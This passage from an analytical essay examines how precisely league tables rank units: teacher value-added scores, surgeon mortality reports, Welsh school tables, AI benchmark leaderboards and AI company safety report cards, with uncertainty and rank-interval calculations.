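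According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the school district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective. Its board defined ineffective teachers as those with an index of −2 or lower, and between 20% and 25% of them left in each of three years.

The court objected on due process grounds that nobody outside SAS could check the scores. The company treated its software as a trade secret, and the district didn't verify the results. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, despite having much more access than any teacher would. *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the American Federation of Teachers, quotes the court's finding that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

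The district settled in October 2017 and paid $237,000 in legal fees (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017). It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they couldn't independently test. A correct standard error would not have addressed the court's objection, because standard errors measure chance variation, not mistakes in the data or code.

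### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient that databases don't record. A surgeon can therefore improve a published score by declining the riskiest patients, without operating any better.

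Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in records of older patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in New York and Pennsylvania − change in the other states

Dranove and colleagues used hospital spending in the year before the operation to measure how ill patients had been. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7.0% for bypass patients in the two states with published reports and rose by 0.1% elsewhere. After allowing for other differences between hospitals, they estimated that the reports had reduced it by 4% to 5%. No such fall appeared among heart attack patients as a whole, so surgeons were choosing healthier patients for bypasses.

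That doesn't show whether the reports did harm, since some very ill patients may be better off without surgery. To find out, Dranove and colleagues followed all the heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to select these patients on arrival.

Bypass operations became more common, but only among patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Patients who had been in hospital were no more likely to get a bypass and less likely to get angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked arteries without major surgery. They had more repeat heart attacks, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths among them rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Hospital spending rose by 3% to 4% on average.

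One clear benefit was that sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the reports had left patients and society worse off in the short run.

Hannan and colleagues in 1994, and Peterson and colleagues in 1998, had reached the opposite conclusion, finding large improvements among New York's bypass patients. Peterson's team estimated that the reports had cut deaths within 30 days by 0.7 percentage points. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had the operation, they found a similar fall of about 1 percentage point in deaths within a year, which they attribute to the selection of healthier patients for surgery.

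Deaths after surgery can fall while total deaths rise. In an invented example, 800 low-risk patients each have a 2% risk of dying if they have surgery, and 200 high-risk patients each have a 10% risk with surgery and a 20% risk without it.

| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons turn away 150 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 850 |
| Deaths after surgery | 36 (3.6%) | 21 (2.5%) |
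| Deaths among patients turned away | 0 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 36 | 51 |

Adjusting for measured illness would remove part of this false improvement, but not the part that comes from what only the surgeon knows.

Following every heart attack patient is the better way to detect such harm. But these patients accounted for only about a quarter of bypass operations among older people, so the results don't show whether the others benefited. The analysis also covers four years at most and assumes that care in New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the trend elsewhere. When Dranove and colleagues compared them with only three neighbouring states, the increase in spending was no longer significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained. A 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein also supports the finding, with 63% of heart surgeons saying the reports had led them to accept only healthier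 candidates.

False precision explains only part of this harm. A surgeon who does few operations may avoid risky patients because one or two unlucky deaths could mean last place, and publishing an uncertainty interval with each score might ease that fear. But a surgeon who sees risks that the database doesn't record can still gain by turning those patients away, however carefully the state presents the scores.

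### When publication improved results

New York's reports may also have improved care in ways the debate over selection leaves out. Dranove and colleagues cite a case study in which a poorly rated hospital changed how it treated patients. The evidence on whether patients switched hospitals is mixed. Pope describes a 2004 study by Cutler and colleagues in which hospitals lost patients after the state flagged their death rates as significantly above the state average, but hospitals flagged as significantly better did not gain any. Dranove writes in *Start Spreading the News* that other research found little effect on patient numbers.

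The best evidence in favour of publishing rankings comes from Wales. England and Wales both published school league tables from 1992, but the Welsh government abolished its tables in July 2001. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) used England as the comparison, since its schools and exams were otherwise very similar, and looked at GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16.

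Burgess and colleagues matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 English schools that had similar results, poverty rates and funding. Before Wales stopped publishing school rankings, pupils in both groups averaged just under 39 points across all their exams, where one point is one grade in one subject. Afterwards the English schools gained 5.8 points and the Welsh schools 3.6. After adjusting for pupils' earlier results and changes in the schools, the researchers estimated the Welsh shortfall at 1.92 points per pupil. The share of Welsh pupils with at least five good passes was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The researchers compare the damage to adding eight pupils to a class of 30.

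Schools in the top quarter of the tables were unaffected, and those with the poorest pupils and the weakest earlier results fell furthest behind. The effect was no larger where schools had more local competitors, so parents' choices probably weren't the main cause. Burgess and colleagues suspect that public embarrassment had been pushing weak schools to improve.

Gaming doesn't easily explain the result. The tables ranked schools by the share of pupils with five good passes, but average points, which didn't count toward the ranking, fell by a similar amount. But both measures come from the same exams, so the study doesn't rule out that English schools were spending more time on exam preparation at the expense of other learning.

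The timing of the shortfall raises another doubt, because it was close to zero in 2004, peaked at 3.9 points in 2006 and shrank to 2.0 by 2008. England had introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005, and Wales followed in 2007, so part of the pattern may reflect how many points these qualifications earned. They made up only about 4% of a typical English pupil's points in 2006, or less than 2 points, so a modest difference in their value couldn't account for most of the gap. The later journal version, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), again found that abolishing the tables had markedly reduced schools' effectiveness. But only one country made the change, so some other difference between England and Wales could still have contributed.

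The Welsh case also partly tests Goldstein's argument for private monitoring. Welsh authorities stopped publishing schools' results in a table but kept collecting them and discussing them with the schools. On exam results, at least, this arrangement did worse than publication. In *Measuring success*, Foley and Goldstein (2012) also favoured internal tables, but they found little good evidence on league tables. They asked for prominent "health warnings" on any published tables.

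England introduced public star ratings for hospitals in 2000, and Wales didn't. Waiting times for planned treatment then fell in England relative to Wales, according to the University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, a summary by Gwyn Bevan and Deborah Wilson, who also worked on the Welsh school study. But the ratings also led English hospitals to game the targets by concentrating on patients whose waits were about to exceed one, at the expense of those who had waited a much shorter time.

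None of this shows that a precise order was necessary. The Welsh study compared public tables with no public tables, and the star ratings placed hospitals in broad groups. In both Wales and New York, the clearest responses came from units near the bottom. If fear of a bad public result drives improvement, publishing a list of clear underperformers might produce much of that improvement, but these studies didn't test that.

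### What is known about AI leaderboards

There is much less evidence on how AI leaderboards affect buyers and developers. Singh and colleagues' findings about private testing and training on Arena data suggest that developers adapt to the leaderboard, but they don't show how many customers, how much investment or which training decisions depend on a model's rank.

We can't get those figures from estimates for hospitals and colleges. A student chooses a college once, while a company can often try several AI models on its own work and switch if one disappoints, so rank should matter less to the company. But AI buyers may have less time to learn that ratings are unreliable. Florida's house buyers had several years to learn this about school grades, whereas a new AI model may replace the old one before buyers have seen its rating change much.

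AI developers can also avoid hard cases in real use, though not on a fixed benchmark. A company could lower its incident rate by withdrawing its model from medical work, even if patients and doctors then relied on something worse.

A service that offers many models could measure the effect of rank with Pope's method:

log(usage) = model's usual level + effect of the week + β × rank + curve in the rating

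AI models would suit this test better than hospitals. A released model mostly stays the same, so when new votes make two nearly tied models swap places, the change in rank is largely separate from any change in quality. The service would still have to allow for price cuts and new releases. A leaderboard could also turn Luca and Smith's comparison into an experiment by showing half its visitors a ranked list and the other half the same scores in alphabetical order.

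## The case for ranking, and the formats that could replace it

Statisticians who agree that league tables are flawed disagree about what to do with them. Goldstein and Leckie (2008), in *School League Tables*, argued that the tables don't give parents the information they need and should no longer be published. Four years later, Foley and Goldstein asked only for prominent warnings. Goldstein (2013), in a guide for head teachers also called *School League Tables*, repeated that request but conceded that readers often ignore them. He also pointed out that some school must come last even if every school has improved. Adding uncertainty intervals or warnings doesn't solve that problem.

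Other researchers keep the ranked table but show how uncertain the ranks are. Marshall and Spiegelhalter did this for fertility clinics, Arena publishes a rank spread, and Xu and colleagues want AI leaderboards to publish corrected scores and tiers beside the usual ranking.

The best evidence on abolition is Burgess and colleagues' study of Wales, which appeared after Goldstein and Leckie's article and counts against their proposal.

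### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has already closed its Open LLM Leaderboard. The company had tested more than 11,000 models for it since 2023, and its *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as archived.

Hugging Face started its leaderboard because its researchers had found published models nearly impossible to compare. According to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers announced scores without code that others could rerun, and mostly used prompts or settings that gave their own models the best chance. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions in the same order. By mid-2024, scores had levelled off, some models had been trained on test questions, and some of the questions contained errors, so Hugging Face switched to harder benchmarks.

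The leaderboard closed in March 2025. In a post on the company's site, burtenshaw explained that it was more sustainable to "share the load" among many leaderboards than to rely on a single company to evaluate every model. The post doesn't mention uncertainty in the ranks and recommends Chatbot Arena, another ranking, as the first place to look. One user complained that independent developers could no longer compare their models with everyone else's.

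The Welsh government could end its school tables because it controlled the publication of the results. Nobody has that control over AI benchmarks, since anyone can run them and sort the scores. If neutral testers stopped publishing, buyers would have to rely on developers' own announcements, which is the problem Hugging Face set out to solve. This is a reason for public testing under equal conditions, but not for ranking, because testers can publish scores without ranks.

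### How well an order carries over to a new test

The strongest scientific argument for ranking models is that their order often changes less than their scores do when the dataset changes. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has studied this with several colleagues. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition models.

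Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet. On one of them, the 13 models that had led the original test all scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review other studies that found large drops in score but stable rankings. In one, Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen took six well-known learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet, trained them on a different collection, ImageNot, and found similar gains.

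Language models agree much less from one benchmark to the next. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the orders using

Kendall's tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in opposite orders

Tau is 1 for identical orders and 0 when the agreement is no better than chance. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks of the same skill, with an average of 0.55 for mathematics.

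Developers train language models on different data, some of which resembles benchmark questions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this gave some models an advantage on particular benchmarks, so before testing the models on each benchmark, they trained them all on the same practice questions for it. Rankings then agreed more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement between two mathematics benchmarks without practice questions.

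LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard now ranks models this way. It suits a company that plans to train a model further on its own data. It doesn't measure how a model performs without that training, which is what a company needs to know if it will use the model as it comes.

### Whether the finding holds among close rivals

We can learn little about the top models from these averages. Zhang and colleagues' list runs from small versions of GPT-2 to models with 14 billion parameters (a measure of size), so many of the comparisons are easy, and none involves a current frontier model. Only 45 of the 1,830 pairs are between top-ten models. If two benchmarks reversed the order of those ten but agreed on every other pair, tau would still be 0.95.

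Even on ImageNet, the models in first and second place swapped positions on Recht and colleagues' new test, as did those in third and fourth. The two models in each pair had the same score on the original test to one decimal place.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) compared automatic rankings with Chatbot Arena's. For almost every automatic method, agreement fell sharply when the comparison was limited to closely matched models. In one set-up, agreement fell by 25 points for models about 40 Arena rating points apart. The top 15 models in Arena's November table were all within 34 rating points of one another.

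Newer models show the same instability. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares its own order of five models with four other leaderboards. Tau was 0.60 against LMArena (two of the ten pairs were reversed) and 0.00 against BrowseComp, a test of web research. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 models that judge other models' answers, and only two stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks. One model fell from 5th to 19th. The benchmarks measured somewhat different skills, and on one of them all 21 judges scored within 13.5 points of each other, so small differences in score moved a judge many places.

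Ranks are least reliable where models' scores are close together, wherever in the table that occurs. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the safest and least safe of 13 models kept roughly the same ranks under different test conditions, while one model in the middle ranged over nine places. The mix of questions also affects rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes tests of 1,000 questions drawn in four different ways from the same large pool. A new mix could reverse the order of pairs of models and change which model a buyer would select, even when the overall order stayed largely the same.

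Hardt's argument therefore supports broad comparisons, such as a new generation of models against an old one, but not the order of the top few models.

### How many tasks it takes to separate two models

More tasks would settle some of these close contests. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many a benchmark needs when both models attempt the same ones:

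tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / gap²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% error rate, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For models with pass rates p_A and p_B, and a correlation of ρ between their results,

variance of the difference = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√( p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B) )

In Kotawala's example, one model passes 65% of tasks and the other 60%, and their results have a correlation (ρ) of 0.30. The variance is 0.327, so the benchmark needs 1,028 tasks. A user can easily make the mistake of multiplying a calculator's or formula's result by 1 − ρ to allow for the shared tasks. With three of the five standard formulas and calculators he tried, doing this gives about half the number of tasks needed.

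The models in the earlier 500-task example disagreed on 12.2% of the tasks. At that rate, the formula gives

| True gap (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 375 |
| 2 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 9,600 |
| 0.5 | 38,000 |

A benchmark of 4,700 tasks, the figure given earlier for a 1-point gap, would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time. With 70 tasks, a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench-Science could reliably separate two models that pass about 60% of them only if their true pass rates differed by about 14 points, assuming a correlation of 0.64.

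Kotawala applied the formula to old results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Comparing five models in pairs on four benchmarks gave 40 gaps, and 11 were too small to separate the models with the number of tasks in the benchmark. Those 11 included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none above 5 points. He then took the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, and compared each with the next one down. Four of the nine gaps were too small. The models in sixth and seventh place were 0.08 points apart, and separating them would take about 2.7 million questions.

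His criterion is stricter than an ordinary significance test. It treats the observed gap as the true one and requires 80% power, which means the p-value must be below about 0.5% instead of 5%. The gap between the models in eighth and ninth place fails this criterion even though its p-value is 0.7%. By the ordinary test, only three of the nine gaps could easily be due to chance. The formula is most useful before testing, when a benchmark's designers can decide which gap matters and write enough tasks to detect it.

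Extra questions also help less if they come from the same few subjects. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points, and 433 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. But the lead came mostly from particular subjects. Once Kotawala allowed for that, detecting it took 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. With the same adjustment, six of the nine gaps were too small to detect with the benchmark.

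### The buyer who has to pick one

A buyer has to choose a model without waiting for results on 9,600 tasks. If the scores are equally precise and the buyer knows nothing else about the models, the top scorer is the most likely to be the best. In the 500-task example, model A's lead of 1 point has a standard error of 1.6 points, which gives A roughly a 74% chance of being the better model. If the leaderboard showed the two only as tied, the buyer would have to choose between them at random.

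This argument is weaker if buyers have information of their own. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, put it into a formula. Suppose that a share q of readers would choose correctly between two tied units, while the rest would guess, and that everyone follows a published order. After a tie, the share who choose correctly is

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

If the publisher ranks the pair instead, everyone is right with probability π, the chance that the order is correct. Ranking therefore helps when π is greater than (1 + q)/2. If no reader is informed, the publisher should rank every pair, however weak the evidence. If 60% are informed, the publisher should rank only pairs whose order is at least 80% certain. For models A and B, ranking helps if fewer than 48% of buyers could have identified the better model themselves.

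Assuming that informed readers follow the published order is a strong assumption. Patients in Pope's hospital study did respond to ranks even when better information was available, but a company that has tried both models on its own work will probably trust its own results. If informed buyers ignore the leaderboard, ranking can only help uninformed buyers, which strengthens the case for a full order. The formula also leaves out harm to lower-ranked units, which matters when regulators or the public use the table to hold those units to account.

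### Grades that balance mistakes against information

Kline and colleagues used the same reasoning to grade employers. They sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large American companies, randomly gave each applicant a distinctively Black or white name, and recorded whether the company contacted the applicant within 30 days. They had enough data to grade 97 companies. The typical company favoured white names by roughly 10%, but the average standard error was also about 10%, so an exact ranking would have contained many mistakes.

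For every pair of companies, they estimated the probability that one discriminated more than the other. A computer then searched for the grades that gave the highest expected value of

λ × (share of pairs in the right order) − (share of pairs in the wrong order)

Companies with the same grade count as tied and add nothing to either share. Kline and colleagues set λ at 0.25, so a wrong ordering counts four times as much as a correct one. For a single pair, that means ranking the two companies only if the order is more than 80% certain. With λ at 1, every company gets its own rank. They also ran a version that used each company's industry to improve the estimates.

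| Report card | Pairs in the wrong order | Expected tau with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 27% | 0.46 |
| Three grades | 3.9% | 0.21 |
| Full ranking, using industry | 20% | 0.59 |
| Four grades, using industry | 5.6% | 0.46 |

The 3.9% overstates the three-grade card's accuracy, because the card leaves most pairs tied. Two companies got the worst grade, 14 got the best, and the other 81 shared the middle one. The card separates only about 28% of all pairs, and roughly one in seven of those is probably in the wrong order. That is still better than the full ranking, which probably puts more than one in four pairs in the wrong order.

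Taking industry into account helped more than changing the number of grades. With industry included, the four-grade card carries as much information as the full ranking without it and has about a fifth as many misordered pairs. But a company's grade then depends partly on how its competitors behaved, and nine companies got the worst grade instead of two.

### False steps between grades

Grades have a weakness that full rankings don't, because a model can be tied with two others that aren't tied with each other. An earlier version of the paper, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), gives an example with three firms, which could equally be three AI models. Their estimated scores are 2, 1 and 0, each with an uncertainty of 1. The top model is 92% likely to be better than the bottom one, so the two should get different grades. But the middle model can't be separated from either of them, because each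 of those comparisons is only 76% certain.

The middle model still has to be graded, and the rule with λ at 0.25 puts it in the top grade if its score is 1.1 and in the bottom grade if its score is 0.9. A change far smaller than the uncertainty therefore moves it across the only boundary on the card. That boundary also separates two models whose order is 78% certain, although the rule requires 80% for a single pair.

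The same problem occurs in the real data, where the company ranked 9th could not be distinguished from the 4th or the 49th, although the 4th and 49th clearly differed. Any set of grades must either separate the 9th company from one of them or give the 4th and 49th the same grade. The tiers Xu and colleagues propose for AI leaderboards have the same limitation.

Readers who treat a one-grade difference as large will react to such boundaries, as house buyers in Florida did when schools got an A instead of a B. Kline and colleagues reduce this risk by printing each company's estimate and interval next to its grade, and by listing the companies in their full order. Readers then get the information in the ranking, but they are again tempted to read too much into it.

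### Partial orders, pass marks and profiles

A partial order ranks only the pairs of models that the data can separate. For the three models above, it would rank the top model above the bottom one and leave the middle one unplaced. This is the most accurate summary of the evidence, but it is hard to print for a large leaderboard. Ten models form 45 pairs, which fit in a diagram with arrows, but the 427 models in Arena's November table form 90,951. A website could let visitors pick a model and see which others are clearly better, clearly worse or too close to call. A buyer would still have to choose among the models that are too close to call.

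A pass mark compares each model with a standard instead of with other models. Kline and colleagues warn that their grades are only relative, so the worst grade doesn't prove that a company discriminates heavily, and the best doesn't prove that it treats applicants equally. A pass mark can show whether a model is good enough, and every model can pass. But it doesn't help readers choose among the models that pass, and a model can cross the mark by chance unless the publisher allows for sampling error, as funnel limits do.

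Pass marks also lack the main scientific advantage of ranks, which is that a ranking can stay much the same when the test questions change. With a pass mark of 95%, ten of the 13 leading ImageNet models would have passed the original test, but only four would have passed Recht and colleagues' new one, even though the order of the models hardly changed. The publisher therefore has to reset a pass mark whenever the questions change.

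A profile lists a model's results on each skill without adding them up. It suits buyers with different needs and doesn't require anyone to defend a set of weights. But each result is based on fewer tasks than a total would be, so its interval is wider. Readers may also calculate their own average. Profiling models on nine skills produces nine rankings, each subject to the winner's curse.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, a small set of rankings for different languages and kinds of request. A computer selects the set to represent 95% of the cases. One ranking was enough under the loosest requirement for how closely the rankings had to fit those cases, but stricter requirements took three to five. A buyer can use the ranking closest to the intended work if it is based on enough votes.

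Even a detailed profile covers only what somebody has tested. In *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, Reiter (2026) describes a study in which AI models had enough medical knowledge for the cases they faced but lacked the communication skills needed to work with patients. The researchers found this through experiments with people, and simulated patients were not an adequate substitute. A leaderboard of medical exam scores would not have shown this problem in any format.

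## Safety report cards for AI companies and models

Several organisations now publish safety scoreboards, which compare AI models or companies on safety instead of capability. In one of the most widely reported, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to give AI companies letter grades twice a year. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies. In the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, eight experts graded eight companies.

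| Company | Winter 2025 score | Place | Summer 2026 score | Place | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 1.32 | 4 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8 | 0.87 | 6 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | 7 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 | F |
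| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | 9 | F |

### From reviewers' marks to a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whistleblowing policies, rewards for finding security flaws and results on safety benchmarks. They sort the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each reviewer marks the domains that match their expertise, gives every company one letter per domain, and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and calculates

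domain score = average of the reviewers' marks in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

Information sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as existential safety, with four.

The published letter grades are consistent with rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that put it below 2.3 and lowered its grade from C+ to C, although one passage of the summer report still lists its grade as C+.

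The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential, and its report gives no figure for how far they disagreed, though their comments show that they did. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. The institute names OpenAI as the leader, but its scorecard shows domain results only as letters, so readers can't see how narrow the lead was.

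### Which places the marks can settle

A reviewer's mark has three parts:

mark = company's level + reviewer's general severity + reviewer's opinion of this company in particular

Since the real spread isn't public, suppose that the reviewers' overall marks for a company have a standard deviation of half a grade point. If all seven marked every domain, the standard error of a company's average is

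0.5 / √7 ≈ 0.19

OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.19² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.27

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to +0.79. On these assumptions, the marks don't settle which company is second.

The standard error of 0.19 also assumes that a strict reviewer is equally strict in every domain. If a reviewer's severity in one domain were unrelated to their severity in another, much of it would average out and the standard error would be 0.08. If the same three reviewers marked every domain, the standard error would be between 0.12 and 0.29. Each domain had at least three reviewers in Winter 2025, and the summer report doesn't state a minimum.

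A reviewer's strictness matters less when the same people mark both companies, because a strict reviewer lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. Suppose the seven reviewers put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind by 0.3, 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0.3 points. The average is again 0.27, but these differences have a standard deviation of only 0.21, so the standard error is 0.21 / √7, or 0.08. With so few reviewers, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96. The interval would run from 0.07 to 0.47, which is entirely above zero, so OpenAI would be clearly ahead. The institute has the marks and could publish this calculation for every pair without revealing who gave which mark.

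The same method gives a rank interval for each company. Nine companies form 36 pairs, so for all the intervals to be right at once, the gap between two companies has to exceed about 3.1 standard errors before one is ranked above the other. The table shows the results for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.64, as in the earlier 500-task example.

| Company | Published place | Rank interval, independent errors | Rank interval, correlated errors |
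|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 1–4 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 4 | 3–7 | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4–9 | 4–8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 4–9 | 4–8 |
| xAI | 7 | 4–9 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 5–9 | 7–9 |

Either way, the top three are clearly ahead of the bottom five, and most of the order within each group is uncertain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart. If four reviewers graded a domain, one of them could move a company's overall score by that much by changing a single grade one step, such as from a D to a D+.

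These intervals cover only disagreement among the reviewers, so they would miss an error that all the reviewers shared. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers have similar concerns. Those concerns don't make their marks wrong, but a panel with different priorities might have weighted the indicators differently, and close agreement within this panel can't rule that out.

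### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The Future of Life Institute lists among its key findings that Meta improved from 6th to 4th and that xAI dropped from 4th to 7th. Several things changed between the two editions besides the companies' conduct. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and one joined. The institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. It also added Mistral, which came last and so didn't affect any other company's place.

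In Winter 2025, the companies ranked 4th to 8th were within 0.19 points of one another. With the same assumed spread and eight reviewers, the gap between any two has a standard error of 0.25, so each of the five could have held any place from 4th to 8th. There was little evidence that xAI belonged in 4th place or Meta in 6th.

Meta's score rose by 0.22, but it would have come 4th even with its old score of 1.10, because the scores of the companies around it fell. Alibaba Cloud climbed two places although its score dropped by 0.11. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI, but fell only one place.

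xAI's loss of 0.52 points is better evidence of a change than its loss of three places. If the two panels' errors were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 0.26, so the fall is two standard errors, on the edge of significance for a company chosen in advance. But readers notice xAI because its fall was among the largest of eight changes, which calls for a stricter test. Meta's rise is less than one standard error. The six reviewers who marked both editions could provide a sharper comparison if the institute published the average change in their marks alone.

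The new indicators don't explain either move. Both indicators are in the current harms domain, where Meta's grade fell from D+ to D- and xAI got an F both times. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so the domain can account for at most 0.12 of xAI's 0.52-point fall.

The survey is a more likely influence. The institute asks each company about practices that are hard to see from outside, such as internal whistleblowing rules. xAI answered in Winter 2025 but not in Summer 2026, and Meta did the reverse. Answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing, where xAI fell from C to D and Meta rose from D- to D+. The answers also give reviewers evidence for other domains. Still, DeepSeek answered neither survey and fell just as far as xAI. Reviewers also credited Meta for publishing a more detailed safety framework, so part of its higher score may reflect real changes.

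### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Because it releases models with open weights, "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that outsiders can examine open models, which acts as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Neither Axios nor *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports a direct reply from the institute. The closest is Krishan's interviews with the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and with Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence. Krishan noticed that the top four were American companies with closed models and that open-weight developers clustered at the bottom. Both interviewees warned against drawing a simple conclusion from this pattern, since xAI, whose models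 are closed, and DeepSeek, whose models are open, have similar scores. Tegmark declined to speculate on whether the leaders did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had worked on safety longest.

One closed company's bad grade doesn't rule out that openness lowers grades, and nine companies are too few to separate the effect of openness from those of money, age and country. Mistral has some grounds for complaint, because one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which it can hardly do once anyone can download the model. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing model weights.

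But openness can explain only a little of Mistral's last place. Mistral got an F in five of the six domains, and it neither published a safety framework nor answered the survey, both of which a company with open models could have done. Open models can also do well on safety benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), part of the evidence for the winter edition, gives an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba 0.79 out of 1 and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.74.

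Mistral's point is stronger for scoreboards that test models directly. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that covers 56 models and combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), the firm tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models itself, without the separate filters that block dangerous requests. For example, an open model might refuse 80% of harmful requests on its own and a closed one 70%, while a filter would catch three-quarters of the harmful requests that either model fails to refuse. The closed model would score 92.5% with its developer's filter and beat the open model's 80%. With the same filter, the open model would score 95%.

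Artificial Analysis wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. The test is fair for that purpose because an attacker who downloads a model can leave out the filter. A company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter needs a comparison that adjusts for test conditions.

### Scoreboards of models

AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, gives AI systems grades without ranking them. Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced version 1.0 with co-authors from many organisations, including Meta and Google DeepMind. The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, which cover 12 kinds of hazard, and a group of AI models judges the answers. MLCommons compares the number of violating responses, those that break its safety standard, with a reference:

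| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

The reference is a composite of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system's grade can therefore change even if the system doesn't. A system that breaks the standard in 1% of responses is Very Good if the reference's rate is 2.5%, but Good if a safer pair of small models lowers that rate to 1.5%. The limits for each grade have also changed. In version 0.5, the worst grade began at four times the reference's rate, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*.

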